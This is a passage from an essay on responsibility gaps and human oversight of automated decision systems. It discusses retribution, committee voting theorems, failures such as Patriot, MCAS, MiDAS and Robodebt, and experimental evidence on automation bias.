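Resentment also matters in practice. Danaher's *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* distinguishes the compensation that victims may want from retribution. An insurance fund can compensate victims without finding anyone at fault, but retribution requires somebody who deserves to suffer.

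Danaher cites experiments in which people punished those who broke a group's rules, even when doing so left the punishers worse off, and others in which people set punishments mainly by how much the offender deserved. As machines take over more work, they will cause more of the harm. A machine doesn't have the intentions that blame requires. Its makers may not have intended the harm or been reckless, and in a large team each person's share of any blame may be tiny. So people will look for someone to punish and find nobody who deserves it.

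Danaher concedes that a strict believer in retribution will see no gap here, since nobody who deserves punishment escapes it. The charge that the retribution gap is incoherent fails because the gap is between the punishment people want and the punishment anyone deserves, and it can exist even if blame is not fitting.

The danger is that people will punish someone anyway, perhaps the caseworker who happened to send the letter. They might also punish the machine, as the hotel owner in the comedy *Fawlty Towers* does when he thrashes his broken-down car with a branch. In experiments, people blamed robots more if the robots were more autonomous or looked more human, and less if the robots explained what they were doing. Danaher worries that manufacturers could design machines to attract blame that the manufacturers deserve.

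*Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)* (2020) argues against relying on the intuitions behind the desire for retribution. Even if these intuitions are unreliable, people will keep having them, so agencies still have to protect their staff from becoming scapegoats.

### Gaps inside a committee

A committee's decision can seem to leave no one responsible even when no machine makes the decision. Suppose the agency's rules require it to buy an algorithm if most committee members find it accurate, most find it fair and most find it affordable. The members vote on each question separately.

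| | Accurate? | Fair? | Affordable? | Wants to buy it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First member | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Second member | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Third member | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The agency has to buy an algorithm that all three members think it should reject. The philosopher Philip Pettit concluded that there may be no individual who is responsible in such cases.

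Braham and van Hees disagree in *Voids or Fragmentation*. They hold a person responsible for a feature of an outcome if she meets three conditions. She must be able to act intentionally and tell right from wrong. Her action must be a necessary part of some set of actual actions that together were enough to produce the feature. And she must have had a reasonable alternative that was less likely to contribute to it. Each committee member had such an alternative, because any of them could have stopped the purchase by answering "no" to one more question. Pettit finds a gap only because he doesn't count insincere voting as a reasonable alternative.

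They accept that other cases leave a real gap in responsibility. Suppose two contractors must each choose how to measure income, by payment date or by the month worked, without knowing what the other will choose. They choose differently, and their software refuses honest people as a result. If each thought the other equally likely to choose either method, neither had a choice that made a mismatch less likely, so neither is responsible for it.

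Responsibility can also be *fragmented*, which means that different people are responsible for different features of the same outcome. Suppose the committee votes on three systems, with the chair's vote breaking ties:

- System 1 uses postcodes and has secret weightings.
- System 2 has secret weightings but doesn't use postcodes.
- System 3 uses postcodes but publishes its weightings.

Each system gets one vote, and System 1 wins because the chair voted for it. The member who voted for System 2 is responsible for the secrecy but not the postcodes, because voting for System 3 instead couldn't have contributed to the secrecy. The member who voted for System 3 is responsible only for the postcodes, and the chair is responsible for both. Braham and van Hees make the same point with a hiring committee.

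They then prove that no decision procedure can have all three of these properties:

- *Non-dictatorship*: no single person can force every possible outcome.
- *Completeness*: for every feature of every outcome, at least one person is responsible.
- *Uniformity*: everyone who is responsible for any feature of an outcome is responsible for the same features.

A procedure that never produces gaps or fragmentation must have a dictator. The proof first shows that under completeness and uniformity, anyone responsible for one feature of the outcome is responsible for all of them. If System 1 wins, a member who did the most she could to get System 2 isn't responsible for the committee's failure to choose it, so she can't be responsible for any other feature of the outcome. Only people who pushed for the winner can be responsible, and further steps show that one person must be able to impose any outcome.

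The theorem requires at least three possible outcomes and assumes that only individuals, not the committee as a body, can be responsible. Any set of outcomes counts as a feature, however trivial, although the proof doesn't need every such set. The theorem also assumes that whichever choice is most likely to contribute to a feature is the least likely to contribute to its absence. A majority vote on whether to buy a single product has only two outcomes, and it can have all three properties if every member thinks the vote could go either way. The theorem shows only that some combination of votes will produce a gap or fragmentation, not that every combination will.

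Braham and van Hees somewhat reluctantly prefer fragmentation to gaps or dictators. Fragmentation forces people to argue over whose share is worse, and it can give members with equal votes unequal responsibility. These drawbacks seem minor for a committee buying an algorithm, since the woman who lost her flat may well want to know who accepted the use of postcodes and who accepted the secrecy.

### Responsibility for the gap itself

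The two contractors could have avoided their responsibility gap by taking turns. The second would have known the first one's choice and could have matched it, so the second alone would be responsible for a mismatch. In *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, Jiang and Naumov (2025) study procedures like this, in which people act once each, in a fixed order, knowing all the earlier choices. They show that many such procedures avoid both gaps and *diffusion*, where several people are responsible at once and each can blame the others. This doesn't contradict the theorem about dictators, because Jiang and Naumov consider only responsibility for one bad result, not for every feature of an outcome.

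Even when people decide in turn, it can happen that no one is responsible for the result. In many American states, a prisoner on death row gets clemency only if a board and then the governor both support it. Jiang and Naumov hold someone responsible for a bad result only if that person or group could have *guaranteed* that it would not happen. If the board refuses clemency to an innocent prisoner, the governor can't overrule it. But the board couldn't have guaranteed the prisoner's life either, since the governor might have refused. An agency would create the same gap in responsibility if it paid wrongly refused claims only when an appeals panel and then the director both agreed.

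Jiang and Naumov's *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) offers a way to close such gaps. If the board had supported clemency, the governor would have been responsible for any execution. The board is therefore responsible for the fact that nobody is responsible, which they call second-order responsibility.

The idea extends to longer chains. Suppose a contractor, the agency's data staff and its lawyers can each in turn add criteria to an algorithm, and a single discriminatory criterion makes the whole algorithm discriminate. If only the lawyers add one, they are responsible in the ordinary way. If the data staff are the first to add one, they have second-order responsibility, because if they had not, the lawyers would have been responsible for any discrimination. If the contractor adds one, it has third-order responsibility. Jiang and Naumov prove that when *n* agents act once each in a known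 order, somebody is always responsible at some order up to *n*.

The contractor put a discriminatory criterion into the algorithm, so it is odd to treat its responsibility as so remote. This result comes from demanding a guarantee. Braham and van Hees require only an alternative that was less likely to contribute to the harm. The contractor had an obvious one, so it is directly responsible under their test. Their test is also closer to how people ordinarily assign blame, and it leaves fewer responsibility gaps.

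Higher-order responsibility is more useful to the people who design a procedure. The housing agency's managers can ask in advance who would answer for each way a claim could go wrong. If the answer is nobody, they can change the order of decisions or the powers of the appeals panel. With three or four decision-makers, they can check this on paper. For large procedures, Jiang and Naumov show that, on standard assumptions, no method of checking for these gaps will be fast in every case.

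## Do rules inside the component hold up in use?

A good rule inside the component might prevent a wrongful refusal or attack, whereas knowing in advance who will answer for one doesn't. But the people who write the rule can't control what will pass in front of the sensor or what others will later connect to the component. A change in either can make a sound rule harmful even if the code stays the same.

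### One rule on two roads

Suppose a weapon has the rule "engage only identified military vehicles". Its classifier detects 95% of military vehicles and wrongly flags 2% of civilian ones. An army first uses the weapon near the front line, where half of the 5,000 passing vehicles are military, and then on a road far behind the line, where 1 in 50 is military.

| | Near the front | Far behind the front |
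|---|---|---|
| Military vehicles | 2,500 | 100 |
| Civilian vehicles | 2,500 | 4,900 |
| Military vehicles flagged | 2,375 | 95 |
| Civilian vehicles flagged | 50 | 98 |
| Civilian share of flagged vehicles | 2% | 51% |

The rule and the classifier are the same on both roads, but the second road has far more civilian vehicles for the weapon to misidentify and hardly any military ones for it to find. To bring the civilian share back to 2%, engineers would have to cut false alarms on that road from 98 to 2, or about one in every 2,450 civilian vehicles.

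A certainty threshold doesn't solve this problem by itself. Suppose engineers calibrated the loitering munition's match value on pictures half of which showed armoured vehicles, so that 91% of the shapes scoring 0.91 were armoured vehicles, or odds of about 10 to 1. On a road where only 1 vehicle in 50 is armoured, the odds are 49 times lower, about 0.2 to 1, so a shape with the same score has a 17% chance of being an armoured vehicle. The munition still calculates 0.91, which is above its threshold of 0.90, and dives. The army could correct the value for each road, but it would need another source to tell it what share of the vehicles there are armoured.

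### Patriot and the friendly aircraft

The Patriot is an American air-defence system that combines radar, software and missiles. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, its crews were assigned to stop ballistic missiles, and could also fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, judged the missile defence a substantial success. Crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none caused damage or deaths among coalition forces.

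Patriot systems also shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three people. On 22 March, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) reports a British inquiry's finding that the computer's criteria were very broad, and that the Tornado's descent happened to meet them. The criteria were based on anti-radiation missiles from all over the world rather than on those Iraq was known to have.

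Several things outside the computer could have prevented the mistake. An aircraft's transponder answers a coded radio signal to show that it is friendly, but the Tornado's had a fault, probably a loss of power, that its crew didn't know about. Nobody had loaded the codes the battery needed to try a second type of signal. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the battery's crew had limited information about other aircraft nearby. They fired, although the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado if they had waited for its flight path to change. The inquiry says they had about a minute to decide, but a US Army study, *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), says they had less than ten seconds.

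In April, US missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18. Operators at two batteries and a command centre had all mistaken it for a ballistic missile, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004).

These losses follow the same arithmetic as the two roads. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the 30-day campaign, and the Defense Science Board put the ratio of friendly aircraft to enemy missiles at 4,000 to 1. The Patriots shot down about one friendly aircraft for every 20,000 flights. That rate might look excellent in a test report, but Hawley points out that American Patriot units engaged only 11 targets, and 18% of them were friendly aircraft.

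The self-defence rule was reasonable, and a US investigation found that the crew that shot down the Tornado had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement (*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*, 2004). The designers had made the Patriot largely automatic so that it could cope with heavy missile attacks, but the army used it where many friendly aircraft were flying. The identification system had already performed badly in many exercises, and operational tests had shown that the software could misclassify what it tracked.

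The Defense Science Board recommended repairing the identification system, sharing information better between air-defence units, and giving operators more control. It also suggested safe corridors for returning aircraft. The British recommendations included checking every aircraft's transponder with a controller after take-off and fitting a cockpit warning that works for every type of transponder failure. Most of these changes are outside the component. New software alone didn't solve the problem. Hawley reports that friendly-fire incidents were still far too common in a 2006 test of an upgraded Patriot.

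### One faulty sensor on the 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, and they change how the aircraft handles when its nose is high. Boeing added a flight-control function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to compensate. If the wings meet the air at too steep an angle while the pilots are flying by hand with the flaps up, MCAS moves the stabiliser on the tail to bring the nose down. This is a sensible rule for an aircraft approaching a stall.

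MCAS took the angle from only one of the aircraft's two sensors. On 29 October 2018, that sensor on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta was reading about 21 degrees too high, so MCAS pushed the nose down although the aircraft was not stalling. Each time the pilots corrected this, MCAS pushed the nose down again a few seconds later. The pilots countered it more than 20 times before the aircraft hit the sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, another false reading set off MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, and 157 people died.

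Other decisions had made the single sensor more dangerous. During development, Boeing increased how far MCAS could move the stabiliser in one activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, so that it would also work at low speeds. Boeing's engineers assumed that pilots would recognise and deal with a false activation within seconds, but the company left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. A US House of Representatives committee concluded in 2020 that the crashes resulted from faulty technical assumptions at Boeing, a lack of openness by its management and very poor oversight by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Indonesia's accident investigators recommended that manufacturers consider how pilots will react to all the alerts a fault can set off, and design for a wider range of pilots.

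The FAA let the aircraft fly again in November 2020, after Boeing changed the software. MCAS now compares both sensors and stays off if they disagree. It acts only once each time the angle gets too high, and it can't move the stabiliser further than the pilots can counter by pulling on the control column. In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, including $500 million for the families of the dead, to settle a criminal charge that it had misled the FAA about MCAS. It made another agreement with the Justice Department in 2025, worth $1.1 billion, and a judge dismissed the charge that November.

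### MiDAS and the averaged wages

The rules for the Patriot and MCAS would have worked if the components had received accurate information, but Michigan's unemployment agency put bad rules into its software. From October 2013 to August 2015, the agency used that software, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), to look for fraud, decide who had committed it and collect the money.

*Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, a decision of the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, describes how MiDAS classified claimants as fraudulent. When an employer's records didn't match a claim, MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire. Claimants had 10 days to reply online or 14 days on paper, and if they didn't reply, the rules treated them as having deliberately committed fraud. Certain multiple-choice answers had the same effect, even if the claimant also said that any false information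 was unintentional. Fraud requires intent, which the software had no way to determine. MiDAS then sent a demand for the overpaid benefits plus a penalty of two to four times that amount.

One claimant, Patti Jo Cahoo, had stopped collecting benefits almost a year before the agency posted a questionnaire to her online account. She didn't answer it, and the agency concluded that she had committed fraud. It demanded that she repay $7,095 in benefits and pay a $28,380 penalty.

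Many of the mismatches arose because the agency's system averaged a person's income over a quarter and spread it over every week, a method the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described in an earlier ruling in the same case. Suppose a woman earns $6,500 in the first six weeks of a quarter, loses her job and claims benefits for the other seven. She truthfully reports no wages for those weeks. MiDAS divides $6,500 by 13 and calculates that she earned $500 in each of them, so it looks as though she has hidden $3,500.

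Averaging gives the right answer for people who earn the same every week, but they are the people least likely to claim unemployment benefits. The method could look fairly accurate when tested on the general workforce, but it would still fail for claimants.

MiDAS also often lacked the information it needed to decide whether someone had committed fraud, because of a problem with importing records, according to Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*. The 93% in that headline comes from an early batch of reviewed cases. The final review covered many more. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) reports that officials reversed 85% of the 40,195 fraud findings that the computer had made alone and nobody had appealed. They also reversed 44% of another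 22,589 that the computer had referred to an investigator. In total, officials reversed about 44,000 findings, and the agency was refunding more than $20.8 million.

In most of the reversed cases, people had received money they weren't entitled to but hadn't intended fraud. The most common mistake was therefore about intent, which the software could not judge. Averaged wages also accounted for 72% of the reversals in cases where staff had some part, according to interim figures in the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). Staff involvement offered limited protection because staff could make their decisions with the same rules as the computer.

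The agency did not follow its consultants' suggestion that MiDAS should only recommend decisions, for an examiner to review. But the consultants had also suggested the averaging, and wanted fewer of the questionnaire's answers to clear a claimant. The US Department of Labor later disallowed using averages to show that someone had worked in a particular week. The agency stopped the automatic fraud decisions in August 2015 and, in a court settlement, agreed to suspend collection and review its old cases. Michigan has since banned fraud findings based only on discrepancies a computer has identified.

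In October 2022, the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle another lawsuit, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Settlement of civil rights class action alleging false accusations of unemployment fraud* (2022). Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants falsely accused* reports that a judge gave final approval 15 months later. About 40,000 people had faced accusations, but the settlement covered only people whose wages or other assets the state had seized on or after 9 March 2015. A news report in the AI Incident Database puts the number eligible for payment at about 8,100, or roughly $2,500 each before legal fees.

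### Robodebt

Australia made the same arithmetic mistake on a much larger scale. The Federal Court's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) describes a scheme that ran from about July 2015 to November 2019. Software took a person's income from tax records, spread it evenly over fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported to the benefits agency. Anyone who couldn't explain a difference had to repay the supposed debt. The agency could take the money from later benefits, tax refunds and bank accounts.

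The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The court refers to many documented deaths connected with these demands, and the new settlement covers people who developed a psychiatric illness after such a death.

The stated aim, to recover benefits paid by mistake, was ordinary. The government has admitted that debts based only on averages had no proper legal basis. A governor with the rule "never demand money without evidence of an overpayment" would have allowed all of these demands if its designers had accepted an average as evidence.

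Two choices outside the calculation made it much more harmful. The scheme made people disprove their debts, which could mean finding payslips from years before, and it removed the staff who might have noticed that something was wrong. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of robodebt* (2023) quotes a royal commission's finding that there was "no meaningful human intervention in the calculation and notification of debts" in one phase of the scheme.

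The government had legal advice that averaging was an unlawful basis for a debt, and a tribunal repeatedly rejected it, but the scheme continued. Most of the 57 recommendations by the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) are therefore about institutions. It recommended giving frontline staff a say in new programs and making sure important tribunal decisions reach senior officials. For automated decisions, it recommended a clear route to a review, an explanation in plain language, and publication of the rules and algorithms for independent experts to examine. It also asked the government to consider setting up a body to audit such systems.

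The first settlement, in 2021, paid about A$112 million. After the royal commission uncovered new evidence, the parties agreed on another A$475 million in compensation, which the Federal Court of Australia approved on 23 June 2026. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* says that people who choose a fixed payment should get it between October 2026 and March 2027. Those who want an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028.

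### A safeguard that works

Fighter pilots sometimes fly into the ground because they are disoriented, concentrating on a target or unconscious. Since 2014, many of the US Air Force's F-16s have carried the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, software designed to prevent this. It compares the aircraft's position and movement with a digital map of the terrain and keeps calculating the path the aircraft would follow if it pulled up now. When that path gets too close to the ground, the system rolls the aircraft level, pulls up hard and returns control to the pilot.

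In 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a tight turn and his F-16 went into a steep dive. His instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover, but the system had already begun to pull the aircraft up by the time the student regained consciousness. The system has saved more than ten pilots.

The rule is easy to state because hardly anyone disagrees about it. No pilot has a good reason to fly into a mountain, so the engineers didn't have to weigh one person's interests against another's. The exception is landing, which is easy to recognise because the aircraft's wheels are down. The system calculates where the aircraft will be in a few seconds, using physics and a map of fixed terrain. It doesn't have to identify objects or work out what anyone intends.

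MCAS also had a simple rule about a physical quantity, so simplicity can't be the whole explanation. The F-16 system's engineers ranked their aims: first do no harm, then stay out of the pilot's way, then prevent collisions. To meet the first aim, they added checks that turn the system off when its data look unreliable. To meet the second, they delayed the manoeuvre until an alert pilot would already have pulled up, so it rarely interrupts deliberate low flying. When the system acts by mistake, the result is usually a few unpleasant seconds, and the pilot can override it.

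The system protects pilots only against the danger it was built for. It doesn't prevent collisions with other aircraft or with towers that aren't on the map. The air force still needs other ways to prevent those accidents.

### When is a rule in the component enough?

A rule in the component can provide most of the control when the component can measure what matters, can detect bad measurements, and has a fairly harmless fallback for uncertain cases. The F-16 system meets all three conditions. The original MCAS could measure what mattered but could not detect that its sensor was wrong, and Boeing fixed this mainly with better rules in the software.

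MiDAS had no measure of intent, so a better threshold or a second copy of the wage records wouldn't have helped. The agency needed a person to ask the claimant what had happened, or a rule that the software must never decide on fraud. Robodebt is an intermediate case. Fortnightly income can be measured, but the tax records didn't contain it. Software that used payslips, and raised no debt when there were none, could have calculated many debts correctly.

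The Patriot is the hardest of these cases for supporters of built-in rules. Tighter criteria would have helped, but an aircraft with a failed transponder can still look like a missile, and holding fire endangers the crew if the missile is real. Much of the remedy has to come from outside the component, through aircraft routes, radio links and checks after take-off. People can find such remedies only by studying the whole system, as Leveson's method requires.

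Machine ethicists can reasonably reply that a bad specification is no argument against specifying rules, just as a foolish statute is no argument against having laws. The benefits cases also show the value of rules that people can inspect, since a tribunal could reject averaging and Michigan's reviewers could count the reversals it had caused. Human officials can average wages too, so giving them vague instructions wouldn't necessarily have been safer.

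The reply is right that these failures don't show that components should have no rules. But it doesn't show that all the rules can go inside the component, because a complete specification also has to cover where people may use it. This part is easy to calculate for the classifier on the two roads. If *m* is the share of vehicles that are military, the weapon correctly flags 0.95 × *m* of all vehicles and wrongly flags 0.02 × (1 − *m*). To keep civilian vehicles below 5% of those it flags, *m* must be more than 2/7, or about 29%. An engineer can write that number in the manual or make the weapon require an estimate of *m* before launch, but somebody has to count the traffic on each road, and count it again when the front moves.

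## Do human overseers catch the machine's errors?

On the road far behind the front, more than half of the vehicles the weapon flagged were civilian. An officer who checked each one before the weapon fired could in principle spare all the civilian vehicles, just as a caseworker who reviewed each claim flagged by a fraud filter could clear every honest claimant. Experiments can test whether people actually catch these errors.

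The best-known obstacle is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. A person may act on a wrong recommendation, or may miss a problem because the machine gave no alert. People also make the opposite mistake, called algorithm aversion, and reject a machine's good advice. An overseer who rejects every recommendation will reject all the wrong ones, but will also lose the benefit of the correct ones.

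### Lending and bail

For *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen (2019) recruited Americans online. They asked 732 to predict whether borrowers would default, and 1,156 to predict whether defendants released before trial would miss court or be arrested again. Each participant judged 40 people from short profiles and earned more for accurate predictions. Some also saw an algorithm's risk score. On the scale used here, a perfect record scores 1, and always answering "50%" scores 0.75.

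| Who made the predictions | Loans | Bail |
|---|---|---|
| People without the score | 0.757 | 0.750 |
| People who saw the score | 0.802 | 0.774 |
| People who made their own prediction first, then saw the score | 0.813 | 0.782 |
| People who saw the score and learned the outcome after each case | 0.779 | 0.751 |
| The algorithm alone | 0.823 | 0.803 |

Seeing the algorithm's score made participants' predictions more accurate, but copying the score would have made them more accurate still. Participants could not tell how accurate the algorithm was under any of the arrangements. When the score was higher than people's usual estimate, participants raised their predictions much more for Black defendants than for white ones. Having participants make their own prediction before seeing the score cut that difference by about four-fifths.

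These participants had little chance of catching an error because in the loan cases they saw the same seven facts as the algorithm, whereas a loan officer can phone the applicant for more information.

A later experiment with 2,140 people tested whether a score also changes what people care about. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, Green and Chen (2020) asked some participants to estimate loan applicants' risk of default and others to decide whether to approve the loans. These were government loans for home improvement, intended partly to help people on low incomes. Seeing the score cut the average estimate from 38.5% to 24.3%. This should have reduced rejections, but they stayed at 22% to 23% because the score also made people more cautious. An applicant with an estimated risk of 30% had an 18.8% chance of rejection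 from people who had seen a score, compared with 8.7% from people who hadn't.

Participants didn't seem to notice the change. Those who had seen the score were actually less inclined to say that decisions should depend on risk. This is a problem for anyone who expects a loan officer to supply the considerations a scorecard leaves out, since the scorecard may make her neglect them too.

### Identifying aircraft

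Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, used a military task instead, with a much larger sample of 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had a few seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then usually received advice from either an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer.

People who knew very little about AI switched their answer after its advice about 20% of the time. The rate was 25% among people with a moderate background and 16% among those with the most. Moderate knowledge seems to make people overconfident in the machine. But the advice was right or wrong at random, so switching was sometimes correct, and these percentages measure how often people deferred to the AI rather than how often they made mistakes.

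In May 2025, researchers gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier survey. On the easier pictures, where a careful person could see the right answer, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of rounds, and the public did so in 9.0%. Those percentages include rounds in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, cadets had an estimated 8.3% chance of following it and the public had an 18.2% chance, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI.

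Military training may explain the difference, but the comparison can't prove it. The public took the test in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, and the cadets had chosen a career in which identifying aircraft matters. The cadets were also students answering a survey, with nobody's life at stake. Still, the result is evidence against treating automation bias as a fixed human weakness.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds, but this figure is probably misleading. The 236 cadets each saw five easier pictures, and about four in nine of these came with AI advice, which makes roughly 524 rounds with advice. The analysis covers 516 rounds, so it seems to include those in which the advice matched the cadet's first answer and the cadet had nothing to change.

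Human overseers can cause deaths by rejecting a machine's good advice. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew overruled the system under extreme stress.

### Professionals at work

Much of the older evidence comes from people with no stake in the task. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that showed automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers on unfamiliar tasks, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. When experts did tasks close to their real jobs, the evidence for automation bias was much weaker or absent.

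In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) studied transcripts of discussions among child-welfare workers and found that the workers disregarded mid-range scores and paid attention to extreme ones. This could be a sensible way to use an imprecise tool, but it would leave families more exposed to a wrong extreme score than to a wrong mid-range one.

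The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system. They corrected fewer of its mistakes when a correction took extra work. People who already had a favourable view of AI also corrected fewer. Many offices create both conditions by buying software that managers praise and asking for a written explanation only from staff who disagree with it.

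### Green's review of oversight policies

Laws and official guidance often treat a human overseer as the safeguard that makes an algorithm acceptable. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 such policies from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by machine, fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven require that human involvement be "meaningful".

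Green argues that nearly all the evidence suggests human overseers fail to catch the machine's errors. An agency can escape a ban on solely automated decisions by having someone approve each result without reading it. Giving overseers discretion to overrule the machine doesn't reliably help, because they often use it badly. Police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct at three times the true rate. American judges often overrule risk scores to jail people whose scores favored release, and do so more often when the defendant is Black. Even explanations of how the algorithm produced its answers can make people trust the wrong ones more.

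One of Green's examples is a 2016 Wisconsin Supreme Court ruling that judges may consider a risk score at sentencing as long as it doesn't determine the sentence. The court upheld one man's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. But risk scores are useful only if they change some sentences, and a judge's freedom to ignore the score isn't enough to justify those changes.

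Green also argues that these policies do harm by making people feel safe about algorithms that nobody should use. He proposes shifting responsibility from individual overseers to institutions. An agency would have to justify in writing both the algorithm and any human oversight, with evidence that people can oversee it effectively. The agency would then publish this justification, and the public would have to review and approve it before the agency could use the algorithm. Adding an overseer would not make an algorithm acceptable if it violated basic rights or was too unreliable.

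The studies of cadets and experts suggest Green was too pessimistic about what people can do. They also strengthen the case for his proposal, because if oversight works in one setting and fails in another, an agency can't assume its own will work and has to find out whether it does.

### Claims that nobody read

ProPublica reported in March 2023 that doctors at Cigna, an American health insurer, had refused more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022. Software compared each patient's diagnosis with a list of treatments the insurer accepted for it and passed the mismatches to a doctor, who could sign off on the refusals in batches. The doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim. Cigna replied that the system speeds up payment for routine procedures, and that nobody goes without care because the review happens after treatment. The figures come from company records that journalists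 obtained, and no court had established them when they were published. If they are right, the doctors had no time to form a view of each claim, so the problem was not automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much.

The case against UnitedHealth rests more on allegation. One of its subsidiaries used a program called nH Predict to estimate how long older patients would need care after leaving hospital. In November 2023, the families of two patients who had died sued the company, alleging that it cut off care by following the program over the advice of the patients' own doctors. They put the program's error rate at 90%, based on how often patients won their appeals. That doesn't measure the error rate for all refusals, since very few patients appeal and those with strong cases are more likely to do so. UnitedHealth says that the program only guides staff and doesn't decide what the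 insurer covers. In February 2025, a federal judge dismissed most of the claims but let those for breach of contract and breach of good faith go ahead, without deciding whether the allegations were true.

The Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters and made many repay years of childcare benefit, sometimes over a small mistake on a form. In December 2020, a parliamentary committee concluded that officials, lawmakers and judges had all failed to protect them, and the government resigned the next month. The Dutch data protection authority found that the tax authority had used applicants' nationality in an unlawful and discriminatory way.

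Part of the selection was automatic. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes a risk model that gave higher scores to applicants without Dutch nationality. An official reviewed the applications with the highest scores but was not told why the model had selected them, and so could hardly have noticed that nationality was the reason. Better reviewers would have prevented only some of the damage, because the harsh repayments came from the law and the way officials and courts applied it.

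### The school in Minab

During the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, a strike on a school in the town of Minab killed about 120 children. American commanders were using the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that helps people find and choose targets, and the strike was not carried out by an autonomous weapon. Kahn and colleagues cite reports that Maven got information to senior commanders in minutes instead of the hours or days it once took.

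Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) says that press reports quoting US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. The Pentagon had not published the findings of its investigation by 26 November, so nobody outside the Pentagon can say how much each factor contributed or what the people who approved the strike saw on their screens.

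If the press reports about the intelligence are right, even a careful officer could have approved the strike, because checking the target against the outdated record that produced it would only have confirmed the mistake. To catch the error, she would have needed a recent picture of the building, or someone with the time and authority to act on the warnings.

### Moral crumple zones

Operators of automated systems can end up in what the anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls a moral crumple zone, where blame for an accident falls on the person nearest the machine, even though they had little control over it. The term comes from the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the operator similarly protects the reputation of the system and its makers. Unlike in a responsibility gap, people do find someone to blame, but that person is either not responsible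 or responsible for only a small part of what happened.

Green gives an example from Detroit, where police arrested an innocent Black man because of a wrong facial recognition match. The police chief and the three companies behind the technology blamed the investigators, and the chief said the software had not failed. The department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Yet the chief had also admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and someone other than the detective had decided to use it in a largely Black city, even though it was known to be less accurate on Black faces.

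The detective was partly to blame, because he could have looked for other evidence, but Elish's idea doesn't require operators to be innocent. Elish warns about what happens when an organisation adds an overseer who can't do the job, as the benefits agency did with the caseworker who had 67 seconds per file. The caseworker won't catch many errors, but she will be the named reviewer on every file that contains one.

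### What helps overseers

The textbook *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists what overseers need, including training on cases where the machine is known to be wrong, useful information when they decide, and the freedom to overrule the machine without harming their careers. The evidence for such conditions is uneven.

More time would obviously help the Cigna doctors, but its effect is unclear in less extreme cases. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), on AI advice to pathologists, notes that earlier findings conflict on whether time pressure increases automation bias, and suggests that the effect depends on the task. Making a check easier, for example by showing a caseworker the dates of both wage payments, may help as much as allowing more time.

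There is better evidence that overseers catch errors when they have independent information. Staff who screen calls about possible child abuse in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, see a risk score but also know what the caller has said. Green reports that *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) found they were able to overrule many of the algorithm's errors. Michigan's reviewers also overturned many fraud findings that had survived an earlier check by staff, who could apply the same rules as the computer.

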